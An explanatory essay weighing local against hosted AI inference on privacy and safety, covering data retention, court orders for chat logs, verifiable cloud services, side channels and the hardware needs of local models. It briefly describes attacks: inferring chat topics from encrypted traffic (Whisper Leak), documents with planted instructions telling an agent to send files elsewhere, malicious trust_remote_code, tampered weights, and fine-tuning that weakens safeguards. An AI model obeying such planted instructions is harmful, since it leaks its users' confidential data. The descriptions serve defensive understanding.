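# Local AI for privacy or hosted AI for safety, and whether verifiable cloud services can offer both

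## What changes when a model runs on your own device?

Local AI runs on hardware that the user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a server in a firm's own office. Hosted AI runs on servers that its provider or a cloud partner controls, and the user reaches it over a network. Most people who have used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude have used a hosted model, but that is starting to change. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, describes how chip makers and Apple now want routine and sensitive work done on the user's own machine and harder tasks sent to the cloud, and notes that the companies selling the machines have an obvious interest in saying so.

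Where a model runs largely determines who can read what people ask it and who can intervene when someone misuses it. Privacy advocates tend to favour local models because no company holds the conversation. Many people who work on AI safety and security would rather keep the most capable models on their developers' servers, where the developer can look for misuse, cut off abusers and protect the model from theft. As a compromise, engineers have tried to build *verifiable cloud services*, which host the model but let outsiders check the operator's privacy promises. Apple announced an early example in 2024.

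### Weights, inference and openness

A trained language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Training is the long process of adjusting them until the model predicts text well. *Inference* means using the finished weights to produce an answer. The software cuts the user's text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and runs those lists through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. This produces a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

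Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can therefore run the model without asking its developer. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

An *open-weight model* is a model whose weights anyone may download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people often call such models "open source" although the developer has usually kept back the training data and training code. Being open-weight is also different from being local. In August 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), people could download them or use them through Microsoft's cloud. Anyone who uses them through the cloud is using a hosted model, and the host can read the prompts.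 Apple runs its own models on its customers' devices. The strongest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are *frontier models*, the most capable of their time. The two companies sell access to these models but keep the weights, so users cannot run them on their own devices.

### Why encryption does not hide a prompt from the server

Hosted services encrypt what users send. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, for data on its way to the company, and a standard cipher for stored data. TLS stops someone who taps the line from reading the message, and the cipher protects the data on a stolen disk. Neither hides the message from the server that runs the model, which has to decrypt the text before inference can begin.

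Messaging services avoid the problem because their servers only pass messages along. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, protects privacy because it prevents the service from computing anything on the message. A large model in a data centre has to compute on the messages it receives. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but in *PCC* (2024) the security firm Trail of Bits considered it still too slow for work of this size in the cloud.

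### One question, four arrangements

A California lawyer whose client wants to get out of a supply contract before a competitor hears of it might paste the termination clause into an AI system and ask how much notice the client must give. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer must not enter confidential client information into a tool that may pose material risks to confidentiality or security unless the client has given informed consent. Relying on a vendor's "generalized marketing assurances" does not count as a reasonable effort to protect the client.

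The lawyer could put the question to a local model, an ordinary hosted service, or a verifiable cloud service. A firm with the right contract could also use a hosted service under *zero data retention* (ZDR), a promise that the provider will not keep prompts and answers after processing a request.

| Arrangement | Who can read the message | Whom a court could order to hand it over | Who can stop the user | Who could copy the weights |
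|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | The lawyer, and anyone who gets into the laptop | The lawyer or the firm | Nobody at a distance | Anyone with access to the laptop; for an open-weight model, anyone at all |
| Ordinary hosted service | Also the provider's systems, and staff with access to its logs | Also the provider, while it has a copy | The provider | Insiders at the provider, or an intruder on its servers |
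| Hosted service under ZDR | Also the provider's systems while they answer; staff only where the contract has an exception | Also the provider, for whatever the exceptions let it keep | The provider | The same people |
| Verifiable cloud service | Also the sealed software that runs the model, but not the operator's staff | The lawyer or the firm; the operator should have no readable copy | The operator, but without seeing the message | The same people |

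With a local model, the clause stays on the laptop if the software around the model is local too. An automatic backup or a web search tool can send the same words elsewhere. Nobody outside can withdraw the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that a government running gpt-oss on a classified network with no outside connection needs no relationship with OpenAI and has no usage policy to negotiate. The same is true of a law firm that runs the model on a computer in a locked room.

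An ordinary hosted service usually keeps a copy of the conversation. When businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain the prompt and the answer. OpenAI keeps them to enforce its rules, so the records that worry the lawyer also help the company find fraudsters. Such records can also weaken a user's legal position. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* recounts that the judge in *United States v. Heppner* held that a defendant's chats with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to authorities.

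Under ZDR the provider's systems still read the clause, but they discard it after answering. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep material where the law requires it, and to keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. Anthropic also retains the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that label requests as likely misuse, so it can act against an account whose text it no longer has. As of December 2026, its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days' retention and are not available under standard ZDR without special permission. A newer arrangement lets eligible customers hold the retained data in their own storage. A lawyer with an ordinary consumer subscription cannot get ZDR.

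Apple's service shows what the fourth arrangement adds. Before the lawyer's device sends a question, it checks which software the server is running. The server's hardware signs a statement identifying the software, and the device compares that statement with a public log of approved software. This check is called *remote attestation*. The device then encrypts the question so that only servers that have passed the check can decrypt it. The server deletes the question after answering it. Apple left out remote logins and general-purpose logging so that its own administrators have no ordinary way to see what the server is processing. In June 2026, Apple began to extend the service to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips under the same requirements, as its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes.

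All three hosted arrangements look alike in the last column of the table. ZDR is a promise about the user's data, and Apple's published requirements also concern that data. Neither exposes the model's weights or does much to protect them. Customers can't copy a hosted model because the file never leaves the data centre.

### Promises and technical guarantees

A provider can promise, in a privacy policy or a signed contract, how it will handle a user's message, while a technical guarantee limits what the provider is able to do with it. ZDR is a promise and Apple's design is an attempt at a technical guarantee, but the two may look identical to the lawyer using them.

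Apple uses two everyday examples to argue against relying on promises. A new version of an AI service might accidentally log sensitive text, and outside researchers would have no way to notice. Engineers investigating a fault might also record thousands of requests at the point where the service decrypts incoming traffic. In both cases, the promise is broken unintentionally. A contract would let the lawyer sue, but only after the client's plan had been exposed.

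Steve Leben, a law professor and former appellate judge, argues in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that a provider's promises have value in legal work. He cites a 1999 opinion in which the American Bar Association allowed lawyers to use unencrypted email. System administrators could open those messages, but law and company policy limited when they did so, and the association thought that sufficient for ordinary matters. By the same reasoning, a lawyer may often use a hosted model whose provider has accepted tight limits, though very sensitive material calls for more protection. Leben worries that the strongest contractual terms may be available only to organisations that can negotiate for them, which leaves out many small firms and people who represent themselves.

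A technical guarantee still requires trust. The user of Apple's service has to believe that the chips correctly report which software they run. The user also depends on Apple's judgement, since Apple's devices accept any software Apple has approved. A mistake in an approved version would pass the check until a researcher found it. But with this design, a secret change or one careless engineer is no longer enough to expose the message. Local inference protects the message more simply, because no provider receives it. The weak points are then the lawyer's own laptop and the software on it.

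### Three meanings of "safety"

The safety argument for hosting conflates three aims that need different measures. *Preventing misuse* means stopping people from using a model to hurt others, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. *Preventing theft of the model* means keeping the weights from intruders and disloyal insiders. *Protecting the user from harm* means preventing damage to the person asking, as when a lawyer files a brief citing a case the model invented.

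The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Misuse belongs in the first group and the invented case in the second. Theft has no group of its own, which makes sense because stealing a hosted model's weights lets others run it on their own hardware without the developer's consent, and most of the damage comes from what the thief or the thief's customers do with it.

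The three aims can conflict. If the lawyer runs an open-weight model, theft is no longer an issue, since the developer has already given the weights away, but misuse by other people becomes harder to prevent. Local inference can both reduce and increase the risk of harm to the user. It removes one place from which the client's plan could leak, but the lawyer's firm then has to look after the model itself. Tse and colleagues note that the host of a proprietary model can repair it for everyone at once, whereas a repair to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its old contracts could do this without knowing.

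### The two cases in brief

For the privacy side, what matters most about a local model is that no third party receives the user's conversations. A company cannot leak, sell or surrender a conversation it never had. Apple observes that data kept only on users' own devices has no central point of attack; a thief would have to break into each device separately. Users also don't have to study a provider's retention terms or worry that they will change. Walther, in *Practical AI for Texas Lawyers*, grants that an outside provider may have strong security and favourable terms, but still ranks local AI as the more conservative choice because using any outside model sends the client's information outside the firm. Like the lawyer in the example, nearly all users have done nothing that would justify anyone in reading their questions.

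The safety concern comes from the same absence of a third party, but it involves the few users who do mean harm. Tse and colleagues write that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. One person can strip out the safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others. Nobody can recall a released model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also stresses. This assessment deserves some weight because Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models itself, and they count privacy and offline use among the real benefits of publishing them.

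They add that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Few people on the safety side would object to a lawyer using a modest model on a laptop to explain notice periods. The conflict becomes serious when the task requires a model strong enough that its developer has reason to monitor how strangers use it.

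## What can happen to a conversation held by a provider?

The privacy argument against hosted AI is mostly about records. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a hosted model has little reason to fear that a curious employee is reading along. The larger risk is that the provider keeps the conversation for an ordinary purpose, such as catching fraud or showing users their old chats, and someone with a different purpose later gets hold of it. Security engineers call a list of the people who might do this, and how each would do it, a *threat model*. For AI chats, the list includes the provider itself, advertisers, thieves, opponents in a lawsuit, the police and anyone who can watch the network.

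### What providers keep by default

OpenAI's 30-day limit on abuse monitoring logs covers businesses that reach its models through its *API*, the interface for connecting other software. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets different terms for people who use ChatGPT directly. The company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days. It also removes Temporary Chats, which never appear in the user's history, within 30 days. Someone who never deletes anything may have years of conversation on OpenAI's servers, along with the internet address, rough location and device they wrote from.

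OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for security, to deal with fraud and abuse, or because the law requires it. If it bans an account, it may keep the content that led to the ban. Even when a business has zero data retention, OpenAI keeps any uploaded image that an automated scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can check it.

### Training on conversations

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer agrees, but it may train on chats from individual ChatGPT users unless they opt out.

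Training on a chat creates a copy that the user can't easily have deleted. OpenAI's promise to remove deleted chats does not cover text that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account for training. De-identifying means removing names and similar details, which protects some people better than others. A question about an ordinary headache could have come from anyone, but if only two firms in the country make a certain valve, a question about leaving a contract to buy it identifies the client without naming anybody.

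A model can also memorise pieces of its training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, until it reproduced names, phone numbers and email addresses from web pages. Some of these had appeared in only one training document. The attack took deliberate effort and could not reliably target a chosen person, so memorisation is probably a smaller danger to most users than the stored chat.

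### Breaches, advertising and profiling

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem. Users could have protected their chats only by keeping them off DeepSeek's servers.

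Advertisers have an interest in chats because people explain their circumstances in them. A search for "notice period supply contract" reveals a topic, but in a chat the same person may add why they want to leave the contract, how much money they have and what they are afraid of. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would start using conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts it shows people in most countries. It promised not to base advertisements on what people told the assistant about subjects such as health, religion or politics.

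Chats may also reach advertising companies through the code on a provider's website. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user in California has accused OpenAI of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that she had agreed to such disclosures by accepting terms and a privacy policy that said it might share users' prompts with third parties.

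### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The largest known legal demand for AI chats came from a dispute that didn't involve the users who wrote them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The newspapers wanted the chats to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their work for its users.

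In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions and API customers without zero data retention, including chats that users had chosen to delete. Enterprise and university customers were exempt, as were businesses with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not store.

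The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's duty to keep saving logs ended as of 26 September 2025, in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). In October OpenAI said that it was still storing some user data from April to September, and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

A second dispute was over whether OpenAI had to hand over chats. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The demand was later reduced to a random sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) gives the sample period as December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI offered to search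 the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied with the ruling.

OpenAI had relied on a precedent about wiretaps. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein thought it did not apply because the callers in that case did not know anyone was recording them, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which stored them lawfully. He also accepted that chats without copied news could be relevant to OpenAI's defence. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the protections he considered adequate. The sample was a small part of the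 billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see what remained.

The Times' lawyers received masked text under tight controls, which exposes users far less than publication would. But on 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs beyond the original sample, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, again after de-identification. The ruling is quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. These logs predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

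By OpenAI's account, all this produced little direct evidence of copying. In a brief of 23 October 2026, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions among the 20 million chats, or fewer than one in 800,000.

Wang denied OpenAI's request for logs of the Times' own use of AI tools. Susskind (2026) reports in *Discoverability of AI Data* that the Times would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for privileged material, at an estimated cost of over $1 million. Wang thought the logs were irrelevant to the main issue, and that the request was disproportionate even if they were relevant. These logs aren't fully comparable to the ChatGPT logs, because ChatGPT's output is much more central to the case. But the Times was a party and could tell the court what searching its records would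 cost. The users who wrote the 20 million chats were not parties, and nobody checked their conversations for privileged material on their behalf.

The dispute has also made deletion risky for the provider, so a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep conversations its users want deleted. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, among other things.

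### Warrants for chatbot records

Police can also ask the provider for a user's data. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Homeland Security agents were pursuing the suspected administrator of websites used to share child abuse material. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts, so investigators asked OpenAI who had written them.

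Few people would object to that use of a warrant. It also shows that investigators can start with the words of a conversation and ask the provider who typed them. A local model has no central store where police could look this up, so they would have to identify the suspect some other way and then seize the computer.

### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

American law protects some conversations from this kind of exposure. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The *work product* doctrine gives more limited protection to material prepared for a lawsuit.

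In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read a defendant's chats with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude to work out his possible defence after he learned that he was under investigation. Rakoff wrote that the claim of privilege failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Heppner also had not sought legal advice in the sense the law requires, since Claude disclaims giving any. Work product protection failed because his lawyers had neither requested the documents nor put their strategy into them.

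Heppner's lawyers pointed out that some of what he typed into Claude came from their advice. Rakoff replied that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

A local model would have helped Heppner only partly. It would have removed the argument about Anthropic's privacy policy, but a local model, like Claude, is not a lawyer. FBI agents also found the documents when they searched his home, so the government did not get them from Anthropic.

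Other judges have been more protective. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which an employer wanted to see how a woman suing it without a lawyer had used AI. According to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026), the judge ruled that the material stayed protected because ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so using it did not disclose her work to an opponent. On 30 March a Colorado court reached a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X*, but it made the plaintiff reveal which AI tool he had used. It also barred both sides from putting confidential information into any AI service unless its provider had promised by contract not to train on the inputs or share them with third parties. Gil (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that by the end of June a Texas court had protected consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial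 dispute.

The rulings conflict partly because the plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado represented themselves, while Heppner had lawyers but used AI on his own. Mintz observes that neither civil court decided what happens when someone with a lawyer uses AI alone in a civil case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions that *Heppner* left open, including whether a non-public AI tool or a stricter privacy policy would change the result. Bloomberg Government warns that paying for a business service may not be enough to protect a conversation, since Rakoff's reasoning could apply to some services that let employees ask legal questions on their own.

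Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and ask whether a defendant who needed an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would lose privilege too. They have a point about the confidentiality ground. Taken at face value, it would defeat privilege on many online services, because most privacy policies allow some disclosure to the authorities. But Rakoff also found it enough to reject the claim that no lawyer was in the conversation, and that part of the ruling is harder to challenge.

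Some courts now protect litigants' secrets from AI providers. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes an order that kept material exchanged in one lawsuit out of AI services that lack secure, closed data handling. Judges in these cases believe that information may escape from a provider's servers, and the privacy argument starts from the same concern.

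### Learning the topic from encrypted traffic

An observer can learn something about a chat without obtaining any record of it. Encryption hides the words sent between a user and a server, but not their size or timing. Most chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and each encrypted packet is about as long as the text inside it. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the user's internet provider, can therefore record the pattern of packet lengths and pauses.

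In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such patterns reveal the subject of a question. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version to a chatbot 100 times and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers to identify the money laundering questions using only packet sizes and timings, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

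The researchers tested this on 28 models from major providers. Their main measure combines *precision*, the share of flagged chats that are on the topic, with *recall*, the share of chats on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because their providers send text in larger batches.

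In real surveillance, sensitive chats would be rare, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the classifier would find one target among 10,000 other conversations. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the targets. That precision depends on the classifier raising no false alarms in a test set barely larger than the 10,000 conversations it represents. If the classifier caught 20% of targets but wrongly flagged just one of the 11,716 Quora questions in the test set, it would raise about 0.85 false alarms for every 0.2 correct ones among 10,000 ordinary chats, and precision would fall to roughly 19%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, says the estimates are projections limited by the amount of test data. It also expects an attacker with more data, or with several conversations from one user, to do better.

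OpenAI responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft copied the idea for its Azure cloud. Mistral, a French developer, did something similar, and xAI also deployed a defence. Microsoft tested the Azure fix and no longer considers the attack a practical risk there. However, CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that random padding lowered the classifiers' score by only about 4.5 points, and that sending fake packets used up to three times the bandwidth. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

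Whisper Leak is one of several such attacks. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, collects others, including a study of an attack that exploits a common technique for speeding up inference. An observer could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy in some settings. The same study showed that an attacker could also extract confidential text from a database the system used for its predictions.

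An attacker who wants to match a chat to a known prompt or topic has to decide in advance what to look for. A match would not reveal the client's termination clause, but it might show that someone at the firm was asking about a listed subject. Other attacks try to recover the words themselves. Microsoft describes one that Weiss and colleagues presented in 2024. They inferred the length of each piece of text from packet sizes, and in many cases they could reconstruct the chatbot's answer from those lengths. If an answer quoted the termination clause, this attack might expose it. A retention agreement with the provider does not help against any of these attacks, because the attacker never needs the provider's records.

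### What an agent adds

When the lawyer pastes a clause into a chat, the provider receives that clause. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, might be given access to the lawyer's mailbox and told to find the contract. While searching, it may read messages about other clients, the other side's replies and anything else that turns up. If it runs all day, nobody decides for each document whether it should leave the office.

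OpenAI counts data from connected services as user content, alongside prompts and uploaded files. Users of its Atlas browser may add browsing data. If users connect their phone's contacts, the company also uploads details of people who have never used its products or accepted its terms. Most of those people will not know that they appear in the records.

Agents are also hard to run with zero data retention, because the service must store something between steps for them to remember what they have done. Under its API retention rules, OpenAI treats its agents service as ineligible for zero data retention and keeps the stored state until the customer deletes it. If a model calls a tool on another company's server, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the model sends. Susskind advises lawyers to ask clients about notetakers and drafting assistants that run in the background, since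 these too leave records that an opponent may request.

### Why should it matter if nothing goes wrong?

Most stored chats will never appear in a breach or a courtroom, but Neil Richards, a law professor, offers a reason to care about them anyway. In *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), he argues that people need freedom from observation while they are still making up their minds. People who know they may be watched tend to read and think what is safe, and they abandon unusual ideas before anyone can test them. In his view, free speech is worth less if nobody has had the privacy to form an opinion worth expressing. He wrote mainly about reading, private thought and confidential talk, and a conversation with an AI system often involves all three.

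*The Dangers of Surveillance* (Richards, 2013) also warns that a record of a person's thinking gives whoever holds it the power to blackmail them, treat them worse than others or work out how to persuade them. This applies to companies as much as to governments, even if the person being watched never changes their behaviour.

The claim about chilling is partly empirical. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures made US internet surveillance front-page news. Traffic to those articles fell significantly. Heavy use of chatbots doesn't rule out a similar effect. OpenAI counts more than a billion weekly users, and many of them evidently confide in ChatGPT, but that count doesn't include the questions people decided not to ask. Many users also may not know how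 long their chats are kept, whereas the drop Penney found followed a burst of publicity about surveillance. The evidence makes chilling plausible for AI but doesn't show how large it is.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy means information moves in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. Under her theory, called *contextual integrity*, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A patient who describes a rash to a doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the same fact has gone to the wrong recipient on the wrong terms, even though the patient disclosed it freely.

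Her account challenges the reasoning in both the Times case and *Heppner*, where Stein and Rakoff each gave weight to the fact that users had voluntarily given their words to a company. Nissenbaum would say that sharing something for one purpose does not make every later use appropriate, and neither does accepting a long privacy policy. Her account is hard to apply to AI chats, however, because they have few established customs, and people use chatbots for purposes as different as web search and therapy. Rakoff declined to treat Claude like a lawyer because privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a human professional who has duties and can face discipline.

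Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can permit monitoring, because it allows a new flow of information that serves the purposes of the setting better than the old custom did. A provider could try to justify scanning chats for attempts to build weapons on those grounds. Selling interest profiles derived from the same chats would be much harder to justify.

### Are contracts, deletion and privacy law enough?

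A sceptic can reply that society already has ways to deal with sensitive records, since banks and hospitals hold plenty of them and most people still use both. The Times litigation provides evidence for this view. The preservation order did not cover customers with zero data retention, and the 20 million conversations did not include deleted or temporary chats. After September 2025, the continuing hold no longer applied to European conversations.

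However, each of these protections has gaps. A contract binds only the provider and the customer, not a thief or someone watching the network, and ordinary subscribers cannot get the best terms. OpenAI also reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Deletion works if it happens in time. A user who deleted a chat in 2024 kept it out of the sample, but a chat deleted in June 2025 disappeared only from the user's screen, while OpenAI stored a copy for the court. Neither user could have known in advance whether deleting the chat would work.

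Privacy law probably protects users best against the provider's own commercial uses of their conversations. It can require an opt-out from training, restrict advertising and give people a right to see what a company holds. It protects them much less against legal demands, because its rights have exceptions for legal obligations. OpenAI's policy for Europe allows the company to keep data under a subpoena and to share it with authorities. After a breach, a regulator may fine the company, but it can't undo the disclosure of the chats.

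The comparison with banks is also weaker than it looks, because a bank has to know its customers' balances to do its job, while a model needs the lawyer's question only for the seconds it takes to answer. If the model runs on a laptop, no other company needs the question at all. A question kept there can still be seized or demanded, as the search of Heppner's home shows. But the police or an opponent must go to the person who wrote it, who will usually know about the demand and can ask a lawyer to contest it.

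## How much privacy and ability does a local model offer?

If a lawyer runs a model on a laptop, the provider never receives the client's termination clause and so can't expose it. Attacks such as Whisper Leak also fail, because no encrypted packets cross the network. The lawyer can test this without trusting anyone by turning off the Wi-Fi and checking that the model still answers. But the lawyer also needs an app to run the model, may want the model to search the web or open documents, and has to look after the laptop.

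### What can still leave the laptop

The app loads the weights, displays the chat and usually saves the history. It may also send its maker *telemetry*, which means automatic reports about crashes and usage. A usage report might reveal only that someone opened the app, but a badly designed crash report could include text from the conversation. The lawyer can look for a setting that turns telemetry off, or use a firewall to block the app's network access. Some apps also list hosted models beside local ones, and picking a hosted model by mistake sends the clause to its provider.

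Web search reveals more. The model writes a query, and the app sends it to a search engine. If the query names the supplier, the search company can roughly infer what the client is planning. Small models need web search more often because they hold fewer facts in their weights, so a lawyer who wants better answers has a reason to turn it on despite the privacy loss.

An agent with access to a mailbox or calendar can leak data in the same way, and a document it reads may contain planted instructions to send files elsewhere. *Local Models Within Reach*, by a developer building a business on data access for agents, argues that a company can at least put a local model inside its existing security boundaries. A customer-support agent could then run on a model that cannot reach the finance department's systems. The company would still need to isolate the agent from other software, check whose authority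 it is acting on and record what it does.

### Malware, seizure and tampered files

Malicious software on the laptop can read saved chats or copy the screen, but it can do much the same to someone who uses a hosted model in a browser. Running the model locally does make the lawyer responsible for the only copy of the conversation, and a two-person firm may be slower to install security updates than a large provider.

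Anyone who takes the laptop, whether a thief or a police officer with a warrant, may get the whole history at once. Disk encryption helps if the machine is switched off and the password is strong. The lawyer can set the app to keep no history, and deleting a chat doesn't depend on a provider's retention rules. But backups may still hold a copy, and a litigant who destroys relevant records can face sanctions.

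The model file is a less familiar risk, because some models come with program code as well as weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a large Chinese model, gives loading instructions that turn on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets the user's computer run that code. The setting is useful because a new model design may need new code, but a criminal could upload a doctored copy under a similar name and use the same setting to install malware.

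A file that contains only weights can't run a program by itself, but someone may have altered the weights so that the model gives bad answers on certain subjects. People who run models at home often download compressed copies from volunteers, whom they must also trust. A *checksum*, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that a download matches what the publisher posted, but not that the publisher's model is sound. Remiddi (2026) points out in *Local AI Is Not Enough* that running a model at home changes where inference happens but doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. With no network connection and no tools, a tampered model can mislead the lawyer but can't send information to anyone.

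A careful user can manage most of these risks. The larger cost of local use is usually in what the model can do.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights must fit in fast memory for it to run at a useful speed. Developers describe a model's size by its number of *parameters*, which here means the number of weights. The memory the weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight.

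A model with 35 billion parameters needs 70 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common precision for released models. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a form of compression called *quantization*, reduces that to 17.5 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at 4 bits.

Real 4-bit model files take up slightly more than half a byte per parameter. The research group Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter for a typical 4-bit model, which gives about 19 GB for 35 billion parameters. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is that size.

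Inference also needs working memory. For every *token*, or piece of text, in the conversation, the software stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Epoch AI estimates that these results take up about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, and allows another 2 GB for overhead. The 35-billion-parameter model then needs about 28 GB in total, which just fits on a 32 GB gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090. At 20,000 tokens, the stored results grow to about 16 GB and the total no longer fits. Newer designs may need less, but a lawyer who has enough memory to ask about one clause may still run out when pasting in the whole contract.

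Speed depends mainly on how much data the computer must read from memory for each token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights for each one. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter dense model, which at 4 bits per weight requires reading about 40 GB per token. Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB a second, so it could produce at most 14 tokens a second, and in practice it produces 8 to 12.

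A *mixture-of-experts* model avoids much of this work by using only some of its weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and the same chip runs it at 40 to 60 tokens a second. Remiddi saw a similar difference on a small desktop AI computer. A dense Qwen model with 27 billion parameters produced about 10 tokens a second, while the larger Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion per token, produced 50 to 70. The faster speed doesn't reduce the memory needed, because all the weights still have to be loaded.

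### Can anyone run the newest open models at home?

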